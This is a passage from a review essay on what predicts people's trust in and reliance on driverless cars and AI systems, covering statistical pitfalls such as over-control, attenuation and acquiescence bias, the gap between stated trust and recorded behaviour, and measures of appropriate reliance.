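The samples differed too. The Melbourne survey pooled 47 countries, including some where most people doubt their government and others where nearly everyone trusts big technology companies. The students all lived in one country, so their opinions of institutions may have varied less. That would weaken the correlation between those opinions and trust, just as the correlation between technology affinity and trust is weaker among volunteers who nearly all like technology.

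The surveys may also disagree partly because they asked about different technologies. Whether hiring software treats applicants fairly depends heavily on the employer that uses it, so people may judge the software by the employer. A self-driving car's main risk is a crash, which people can imagine without thinking about any organisation. Neither survey tested this explanation, because neither asked about both kinds of system.

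### When risk and benefit beliefs carry the effect of trust in institutions

Trust in a carmaker may work by leading people to believe that its cars crash less. If so, the belief is a mediator, and holding it constant in a model will hide the effect of trust, a mistake statisticians call over-control. In the Ohio State survey, holding trust in the car constant probably hid the effect of a manufacturer's integrity in the same way.

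*Simplifying acceptance* (Aasvik, Ulleberg and Hagenzieker, 2024), a Norwegian study that measured liking for technology, surveyed 1,902 people about small driverless buses that passengers would order through an app. The same team ran the experiment with texts about official approval and used a similar measure of tech-savviness in both studies.

In a model with only background characteristics, tech-savviness predicted intention to use the buses with a standardised coefficient of 0.25. Adding a broad score for acceptance of the buses, which covered trust, usefulness, safety and ease of use, reduced the coefficient to −0.02.

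The study's correlations show why. Tech-savviness correlated at 0.25 with intention and at 0.31 with the acceptance score, and the acceptance score correlated at 0.86 with intention. With only these two predictors, the coefficient for tech-savviness is

(0.25 − 0.31 × 0.86) ÷ (1 − 0.31²) = −0.02

Tech-savvy people were more willing to use the buses, and their more favourable view of the buses explained the whole difference. Someone who read only the −0.02 would wrongly conclude that liking technology is unrelated to willingness to ride.

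Which figure to use depends on the purpose. If an operator already knows what a customer thinks of its buses, it learns nothing more from knowing how tech-savvy she is. An operator that wants to know who will sign up first should use the 0.25. A carmaker deciding whether to repair its reputation should likewise not adjust for beliefs about its cars that a better reputation would improve.

Over-control cannot fully explain why the surveys disagree, though. The Melbourne model also controlled for expected benefits and perceived risks, and the institutional predictor was still the strongest.

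Kaufman and colleagues' results also do not show that risk and benefit beliefs are mediators. The same results would appear if some students liked everything about driverless cars, including the companies that make them, or if students who already trusted the cars played down the risks to justify their opinion.

Kaufman and colleagues offer two explanations. Students may realise that the cars will work well only if the organisations that build and regulate them do, or some students may simply trust more easily than others. The first explanation would make mediation likely. Under the second, a better opinion of carmakers might not change anyone's trust in the cars.

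Experiments are the best way to choose between these accounts. In the Ohio State experiment, messages about a manufacturer's integrity changed people's willingness to ride, so some of the effect does start with the company. A fuller test would change people's opinion of a carmaker and then measure both their beliefs about crashes and their trust in the car. If those beliefs mediate the effect on trust, they should change too.

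### Why short measures look weak

Random error in people's answers also affects the rankings. As with the short scales of attitude to AI, it weakens the observed correlation, which equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. This effect is called attenuation.

Suppose technology affinity and trust in carmakers both have a true correlation of 0.50 with trust in driverless cars, and the scale for trust in driverless cars has a reliability of 0.90. If a researcher measures affinity with the nine-item ATI scale, whose reliability Lezhnina and Kismihók put at 0.90, she will observe a correlation of 0.50 × √(0.90 × 0.90) = 0.45. If she measures trust in carmakers with one question that has a reliability of 0.50, she will observe 0.50 × √(0.50 × 0.90), or about 0.34. Affinity will look like a predictor about a third stronger, although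 the true correlations are equal.

Kaufman and colleagues used one question for each institution, and their random forest did not correct for measurement error. The Melbourne researchers used several questions and a method that allows for measurement error, so it did not weaken their institutional predictor. This is probably one of the main reasons why institutional trust was a stronger predictor in their survey.

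Kaufman and colleagues also entered the four affinity questions separately, so error affected each of them just as it affected the institutional questions. We can roughly estimate the effect of combining the questions in each group by assuming that they all correlate at 0.5 with one another. The correlation between their average and trust is then the sum of their separate correlations with trust divided by √(k + 0.5k(k − 1)), where *k* is the number of questions. This gives about 0.43 for the three institutions (1.06 ÷ √6) and about 0.30 for the four affinity questions (0.96 ÷ √10).

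Trust in institutions therefore still predicts better than affinity among these students, even though affinity was measured with one more question. The 0.5 is an assumption, but the result would hold for any plausible value that was similar for both groups of questions.

### Answers from a single questionnaire

Kaufman and colleagues, like the Melbourne researchers, took every measure from one questionnaire, so a habit of agreeing with survey statements may have affected many of the answers. If that habit accounts for 10% of the variation in each of two favourably worded measures, it adds about 0.10 to their correlation. If one of the measures is worded unfavourably, the same increase weakens a negative correlation, so a real correlation of −0.40 between worry and trust would appear as about −0.30.

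Kaufman and colleagues' data fit this pattern. The high-trust and low-trust groups differed by an average of 0.73 standard deviations on the nine statements about benefits, but by only 0.41 on the eight statements that begin "I am concerned" or "I am afraid". The survey's list of risks also included one favourable statement, that the respondent would find an autonomous vehicle easy to use. The groups differed by 1.14 on that statement, more than on any other specific risk or benefit.

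So perceived risk may look less important than perceived benefit partly because researchers usually word risks as complaints and benefits as praise. But this cannot be the whole explanation. The earlier survey of US adults asked people to rate risk and benefit from "extremely low" to "extremely high", so a habit of agreeing with statements could not affect their answers, and benefit still correlated more strongly with trust (0.61) than risk did (−0.37).

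Kaufman and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks, answered implausibly fast or repeated the same pattern of answers. This screens out careless respondents, but not conscientious students who tend to agree with every statement. Asking about institutions one month and about cars the next would remove the effect of a passing mood, but not that of a lasting habit of agreeing.

### One general attitude

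The most radical criticism of these rankings is that the attitudes are not separate. On this view, people have one overall opinion of driverless cars, and trust, perceived usefulness, perceived safety and the intention to ride all express it. The other measures would then predict trust much as hotel guests' ratings of the breakfast predict their ratings of the staff, because both ratings largely reflect whether the guests enjoyed their stay.

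de Winter and Nordhoff (2022), in *Acceptance of conditionally automated cars*, tested this idea of a general acceptance factor with a large set of data. A European research project had asked people in 17 countries how far they agreed with statements about level 3 cars, which still need a driver. The analysis covered 18,590 people and 41 statements, written to measure trust, usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use, social influence and several other attitudes.

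One factor explained 55% of the variation in the answers, and no other explained more than 4%. If all the statements were equally related, any two would have a correlation of about 0.53. The statements about trusting the car for everyday travel, intending to use it and finding it useful had almost equal loadings on this factor (0.82, 0.83 and 0.83), so it did not separate trust from intention or usefulness.

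De Winter and Nordhoff could also sort the statements into six sensible groups, such as "enjoyment" and "safety and trust". But scores for the groups correlated at between 0.54 and 0.82, which made comparisons between them unreliable. For example, older people scored slightly lower on ease of use (a correlation of −0.12). Yet in a model that used three groups together to predict age, ease of use had a positive coefficient of 0.09, as if older people found the cars easier to use. Any study that ranks trust, safety and usefulness by their coefficients in one model risks being misled in the same way.

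The Norwegian study found much the same for driverless buses. Background characteristics alone explained 9% of the variation in intention. Adding one question about trust in the bus and one about its usefulness to the respondent raised this to 71%. Adding three longer scales, built from most of the survey's other questions, raised it by less than six more percentage points.

Correcting for measurement error makes the overlap look even larger. The acceptance score had a reliability (alpha) of 0.92. If the intention measure had a reliability of 0.90, the observed correlation of 0.86 implies a true correlation of about 0.95. Aasvik and colleagues suggest that intention might belong inside the general factor.

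If trust in driverless cars works the same way, Kaufman and colleagues' risk and benefit questions predicted trust so well mostly because both sets measured how much the students liked the idea of the cars.

### Replies to the criticism

In Aasvik and colleagues' confirmatory factor analysis, a single factor for everything they asked fitted badly (CFI = 0.82, RMSEA = 0.14), and four factors fitted much better (CFI = 0.95, RMSEA = 0.08). However, trust, usefulness and the risk of using the bus all stayed in the first factor. The other three covered sharing a bus with strangers, feeling safe around certain groups of passengers, and the importance of design, comfort and travel time. The better fit shows that people have separate opinions about sitting next to strangers, but not that they separate trust from perceived risk or benefit.

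The general factor could also be a product of careless answering. De Winter and Nordhoff tested this by comparing people who finished the questionnaire in under 10 minutes with those who took more than 20. The factor explained 60.0% of the variation in the fast group and still explained 48.6% in the slow group, so careless answering seems to account for only part of it.

Aasvik and colleagues argue that answering habits were not a serious problem in their survey, because such habits should have made all four factors correlate strongly, and the factors did not. But most of the statements about other passengers were complaints, such as not liking to sit so close to others. A habit of agreeing would make people endorse both those complaints and praise for the bus, which would hide a link between the factors instead of strengthening it.

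One statement in the same survey, that the bus would be risky to use, provides better evidence. After reverse-scoring, it loaded at 0.76 on the general factor, close to the favourable statements. A habit of agreeing with everything would have pushed the loading in the opposite direction, so the general attitude seems to be largely real.

A general attitude can be real and still have parts that respond to different causes. Aasvik and colleagues report from related work that neuroticism matters more for how safe people think the buses are than for how much they expect to enjoy them. An event could also change one part of the attitude without changing another. After a fatal crash, a commuter might think driverless taxis are much less safe but just as useful as before. A survey taken on a single day could not show this change because it only compares people with one another.

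The overlap criticism applies much less to technology affinity and institutional trust. Neither of the two studies of the general factor measured trust in companies or regulators, and tech-savviness correlated at only 0.31 with acceptance of the buses. Kaufman and colleagues' questions about institutions do not mention cars, and a student can trust carmakers without wanting to be driven by a computer. In their data, the full trust score correlates at about 0.46 with trust in carmakers and about 0.80 with the overall balance of risk and benefit. The smaller correlation is more useful for understanding where trust comes from, because the larger one comes partly from asking the same question twice.

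## From stated trust to actual reliance

People who say they trust AI also say they use it more. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between trust in AI systems and how often people used them, and 0.46 between employees' trust in AI for work and their use of it at work. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), which tests a questionnaire on trust in generative AI, reports a similar correlation of 0.44.

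These correlations are between the trust people report and the behaviour they report. The link is usually much weaker when researchers record the behaviour directly.

### Why people use AI that they don't trust

In the Melbourne survey, 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. If trust and use both follow a bell curve, their correlation of 0.48 implies that this group was nearly 30% of people surveyed, or more than two in five regular users.

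Part of the gap comes from the definitions. "Regularly" included people who used AI once every few months, and only 38% used it every week or every day. The trust question also covered systems that other people choose, such as hiring software, while the question about use covered tools that people choose themselves. The gap is small in the answers about work, which are easier to compare. Among employees, 58% used AI regularly at work and 53% were willing to trust it for work.

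In the 17 countries the researchers surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while the share of employees who used it at work rose from 54% to 67%.

Trust can fall while use rises even though the two are positively correlated, because the correlation is measured across people at one point in time. Suppose everyone in an office becomes a little more doubtful about a chatbot after it invents a few facts, and everyone also starts using it twice as often. The most trusting people will still be the heaviest users, so the correlation will not change.

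The two trends may also involve different people. The researchers drew a new sample in 2024, so they can't show that the same people came to trust AI less and use it more. Use at work grew most in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, from 34–37% to 58–66%. Willingness to rely on AI fell most in Japan (43% to 21%) and Brazil (67% to 53%).

People who use AI systems without trusting them probably often do so because the systems are useful. In the 2024 survey, 65% of people believed that AI systems were technically able to give accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52% believed that they were safe and ethical. A shop manager might think that a chatbot writes excellent job advertisements and still worry about what happens to the information she types into it.

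The reasons people gave for not using AI also suggest this. Of the 27% of employees who never intentionally used it at work, 58% said it was not helpful or necessary for their job, and only 12% said they did not trust it. About 3% of all employees therefore gave distrust as a reason for not using AI at work.

Pressure at work may increase AI use. Almost half of employees (48%) worried about being left behind if they did not use AI, and in the 17 countries the share who said their organisation used it rose from 34% to 71%. But 70% of those who used AI at work used free public tools, while 42% used tools from their employer, so a lot of this use was probably voluntary.

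The survey did not test whether low stakes or habit also affect reliance, though both plausibly do. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a birthday speech can read it before the party, so they risk almost nothing and hardly need to trust it. Once they use the chatbot every day, they may turn to it without thinking about trust.

Convenience can also outweigh trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students thought aloud as they compared answers from AI with answers from human experts. They trusted the experts more but relied more on the AI, which was always available and private. A student embarrassed to ask a professor a basic question can ask a chatbot at midnight. Interviews like these can uncover reasons, but they can't show how common each reason is.

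### Trust ratings and recorded behaviour

Trust strongly predicts what people say they will do. The meta-analysis *Predictors of health care practitioners' intention to use AI-enabled clinical decision support* (2024) pooled the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.73 between trust and clinicians' intention to use such systems. Innovativeness, which is closer to technology affinity than trust is, correlated with intention at 0.54. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, pooled 40 studies and found that trust and attitudes predicted the intention to use AI.

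Trust is much more weakly related to behaviour. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected studies that measured both people's trust ratings and their dependence on automation, meaning whether they switched it on or agreed with its recommendations. The average correlation was 0.15, so trust explained about 2% of the variation in dependence, compared with 53% for a correlation of 0.73.

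The correlations between trust and dependence in Patton's review ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from a study of six people. Those from samples of at least 100 average about 0.20, so small studies do not explain the low overall correlation. The published version, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also covers experiments that varied the automation's reliability. In these, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

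Behaviour can also change when trust does not. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an automated aid for identifying colours. For one group its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% during the task, and for the other it fell from 100% to 50%. The groups' trust ratings did not differ at any point, but their dependence on the aid followed its accuracy. The ratings alone would not have shown this change in behaviour.

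The table puts these results next to others for AI, in order of size.

| Source | Attitude | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Predictors of health care practitioners' intention to use AI-enabled clinical decision support* | Trust | Clinicians' stated intention to use AI | 0.73 |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Trust in AI | Reported frequency of use | 0.48 |
| *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* | Trust in the advice just received | Following that advice | 0.35 |
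| The same | Trust in automated systems | Following that advice | 0.24 |
| Küper and colleagues | Trust in a diagnostic system | Moving towards its rating | About 0.24 |
| Patton | Trust in automation | Recorded dependence | 0.15 |
| *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* | Propensity to trust | Following the advice | 0.07 |

The three rows from the TAIGHA study are especially useful because they describe the same behaviour by the same people. All 146 participants made a decision about a health problem, received conflicting advice from an AI system, and could then change their decision. The more closely a question concerned that advice, the better it predicted what they did. Propensity to trust, the most general measure, had a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.23, so it may be unrelated to their behaviour.

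This matters for affinity and institutional trust, which are at least as general as propensity. Suppose trust in carmakers correlates at 0.46 with trust in driverless cars, as it seemed to among the students Kaufman and colleagues studied, and trust in driverless cars correlates at 0.15 with behaviour. If trust in carmakers affects behaviour only through trust in the cars, it will correlate with behaviour at about 0.07 (0.46 × 0.15), which almost any study of a few hundred people would probably fail to detect.

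The low correlations partly reflect how researchers measure behaviour. One decision is a poor sample of a person's habits, so measuring only one weakens correlations, as a short questionnaire does. Many laboratory studies also give everyone the same machine, so participants have less reason to differ in trust than people who use different machines in daily life.

Factors other than trust also strongly influence behaviour. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US military aviators handled several simulated flight tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither their general propensity to trust technology nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it (all *p* > 0.48). They handed over some kinds of task more readily than others, and they accepted more of the system's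 prompts when their workload was higher. A study of 17 people would usually miss a modest effect of trust, but this one did detect the effects of task type and workload.

A hard task can push trust and reliance in opposite directions. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that an automated aid tends to make more mistakes on harder problems, which lowers people's trust in it, but people also become less sure of themselves and so may depend on it more. A new security guard who can't interpret a blurred X-ray of a suitcase, for example, may follow the computer's verdict.

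Liking a source of advice may also have little effect on behaviour when money is at stake. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people preferred the AI's advice, but neither AI nor human advice changed their behaviour in decisions with a financial incentive.

### After a first driverless ride

Getting into a driverless taxi is a clearer act of reliance than agreeing with a computer in a laboratory. Wang, Hu and colleagues, in *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, studied 30 people who had never ridden in an autonomous vehicle. In late 2023, each rode about 15 kilometres through Guangzhou, China, in a commercial driverless taxi run by Pony.ai, and answered six questions about trust before the ride and six after it.

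Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). Men's willingness to pay for driverless rides also rose, by 0.69 points. Women's showed no significant change, but only ten women took part.

The rise may overstate the effect of an ordinary first ride, because two experimenters sat in the car and every ride went smoothly. Several questions also changed from general to specific. Before the ride, people rated whether they *would* feel safe in an autonomous vehicle, and afterwards whether they *had* felt safe in this one. Someone can truthfully give a higher rating to the second question without expecting the next ride to be any safer.

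Wang and colleagues measured personality and experience, but not technology affinity or trust in Pony.ai. People higher in openness trusted the vehicles more, and there was no clear sign that the ride narrowed that gap. Experience with driver-assistance systems made no detectable difference to trust. Li, Yao and Shi found the opposite result for openness in a simulator. Drivers in that simulator could take over, so the curious ones could test the system against their own driving, which taxi passengers cannot do.

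Evidence about regular customers is thinner. The survey in *From Trial to Deployment* took place mainly in Wuhan, and its online part gathered 211 responses in March 2025. More than 70% agreed that driverless taxi rides were comfortable, and more than 65% felt reassured when riding in one. People who dislike their first ride are unlikely to become customers, though, and a one-time survey cannot show whether riding changed anyone's opinion. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) also studied driverless taxi users in several cities, concentrating on their experiences and the design of the service. It describes earlier design research as relying on interviews, surveys and simulations.

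We therefore don't know how much affinity or institutional trust matters to people who ride often. Lee and See argue that predispositions matter less as a relationship develops, which suggests that the influence of both should fade. Mosaferchi and colleagues found a link between affinity and trust after a ride, but the students in their study spent only ten minutes in the car.

Trust in the company may fade more slowly than affinity, because riding gives passengers little information about rare dangers. Suppose one taxi service has a serious crash once in every 100,000 rides and another once in every 10,000. A passenger who takes 100 rides has a 99.9% chance of no serious crash with the first service and a 99.0% chance with the second. She can hardly tell them apart from experience, although the second is ten times as dangerous. She will learn how smoothly the car brakes and whether it arrives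 on time, but she still has to depend on the company, the regulator or published statistics to judge the risk of a serious crash.

A company could test this by measuring new customers' technology affinity and their trust in the company before their first ride, then comparing both with the number of rides they take over the next year. As in studies of volunteers who already like technology, both attitudes would probably look like weaker predictors among regular riders, because few of them would have very low trust.

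### Whether enthusiasts and loyal customers check less

In the Melbourne survey, 66% of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it, 24% only rarely and 42% at least sometimes. Among the same employees, 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

In the survey, AI literacy was associated with both more trust in AI and more critical engagement, such as verifying output before using it. This is some evidence against the idea that people who trust AI more check it less. Complacent use correlated with strain at work (0.31), so some employees may skip checks because they are short of time. These are self-reports, however, and people who feel skilled with AI may overestimate how carefully they check it.

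*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cautions that people who say they trust unchecked AI output may still check it. In that study, people who had tried an AI tool for reviewing research literature rated their trust in its summaries "without additional human checking". Among 23 non-researchers, 43.5% gave one of the two highest ratings, compared with 30% of 40 researchers, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.38).

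The limited evidence suggests that technology affinity does not lead to excessive reliance. The dermatologists with high ATI scores did not follow the diagnostic system more than their colleagues, and the more open drivers in the simulator checked the automation more often. But the dermatologists were experts, and openness is a poor proxy for technology affinity.

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* links higher trust in generative AI to higher technology readiness (a correlation of 0.40) and to stronger self-reported tendencies towards addiction to it (0.38). This raises the concern that technology enthusiasts might become more dependent on AI, though the two correlations do not establish that readiness and addiction go together.

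Misplaced trust could do the most immediate harm in driver assistance. According to *How Can I Trust You?*, a driver who trusts a level 3 system will probably keep it switched on and watch the road less. Level 3 systems are meant to be used this way, but watching the road less is dangerous with level 2 assistance.

Patton found some support for this link. People who trusted automation more looked at it or its data less, with an average correlation of −0.31. However, the average comes from only three correlations, two from the same 35 people and one from six people. It also leaves out a study in which people had to click to see more information. In that study, people with more trust looked at more of it (a correlation of 0.35).

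We can use the −0.31 correlation between trust in the vehicle and monitoring to roughly estimate how trusting a carmaker affects monitoring. If trust in carmakers correlates at 0.46 with trust in the vehicle, and affects monitoring only through that trust, it should correlate at about −0.14 with monitoring (0.46 × −0.31). The same calculation gives −0.06 for enjoying the analysis of technology, which correlated at about 0.20 with trust. Drivers who trust the carmaker might therefore monitor their cars slightly less, but this would explain only about 2% of the variation in monitoring between drivers.

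The first correlation in that estimate comes from students answering questions about driverless cars, and enthusiasts might watch a system more closely out of curiosity, regardless of how much they trust it. Kraus, Forster and colleagues varied the car's brand in an online experiment, so they could not record where drivers looked. A better test would randomly assign a good or a poor brand reputation to the same driver-assistance system in a simulator and record how long drivers take their eyes off the road.

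### Why more trust is not better judgement

If a predictor raises trust in good and bad systems alike, it doesn't show whether that trust is calibrated. To assess calibration, researchers need to know when the system was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. People rely appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

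Two measures capture this. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose three doctors each disagree with an AI system about 30 skin lesions. The wary doctor changes her mind one time in five and the trusting doctor four times in five, whoever is right. The discriminating doctor changes her mind four times in five when the system is right and one time in five when it is wrong. A good system is right on 20 of the 30 lesions, and a poor one on only 10.

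| Doctor | RAIR | RSR | Correct out of 30, good system | Correct out of 30, poor system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 20% | 80% | 12 | 18 |
| Trusting | 80% | 20% | 18 | 12 |
| Discriminating | 80% | 80% | 24 | 24 |

A doctor who trusts an AI system does better than a wary one if the system is good and worse if it is poor. Neither doctor can tell good advice from bad, so their results depend on which system the hospital bought.

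The real dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study followed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Those with more trust in the system switched to its correct advice more often, but also gave up their own correct answers more often. The paper reports that trust explained 24% of the variation in the first measure and 21% in the second. Its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%, so the percentages seem to be correlations (0.24 and −0.21) reported as shares of variance. Either way, more trust moved these doctors from the first row of the table towards the second, not the third.

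A well-regarded brand could make people trust a car more, whether its software is excellent or full of faults. That trust improves their judgement only if companies with good reputations make safer cars. Similarly, trust in a regulator helps people judge driverless taxis if the regulator keeps dangerous ones off the road, but misleads them if it approves whatever companies submit. Surveys that correlate trust in institutions with trust in machines do not measure whether reputable companies make safer cars or whether regulators keep dangerous ones off the road.

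Affinity could in principle improve judgement directly, but it did not detectably do so among the dermatologists. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, says that a trust score "alone cannot establish good judgment". It also describes a questionnaire that distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative reliance on AI in problem solving. A writer who rewrites a chatbot's draft and one who pastes it into an email might give the same trust rating and use the chatbot equally often, but would score differently on that questionnaire.

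Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies that measured it objectively in AI-assisted decisions, and these used three different conceptions of it. Attempts to improve it had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies had novice participants, so the results may not apply to experts such as dermatologists.

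The fall in trust since 2022 raises the same problem on a larger scale. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that employees who had encountered errors and invented facts went through a "healthy recalibration" of their trust. That is plausible if people had expected too much of AI before they used it. But most of the tools they used in 2024 were not the ones they had in mind in 2022, and the survey did not measure how accurate either set was. A nine-point fall in willingness to rely on AI could have brought people closer to the right level of trust or taken them below it.
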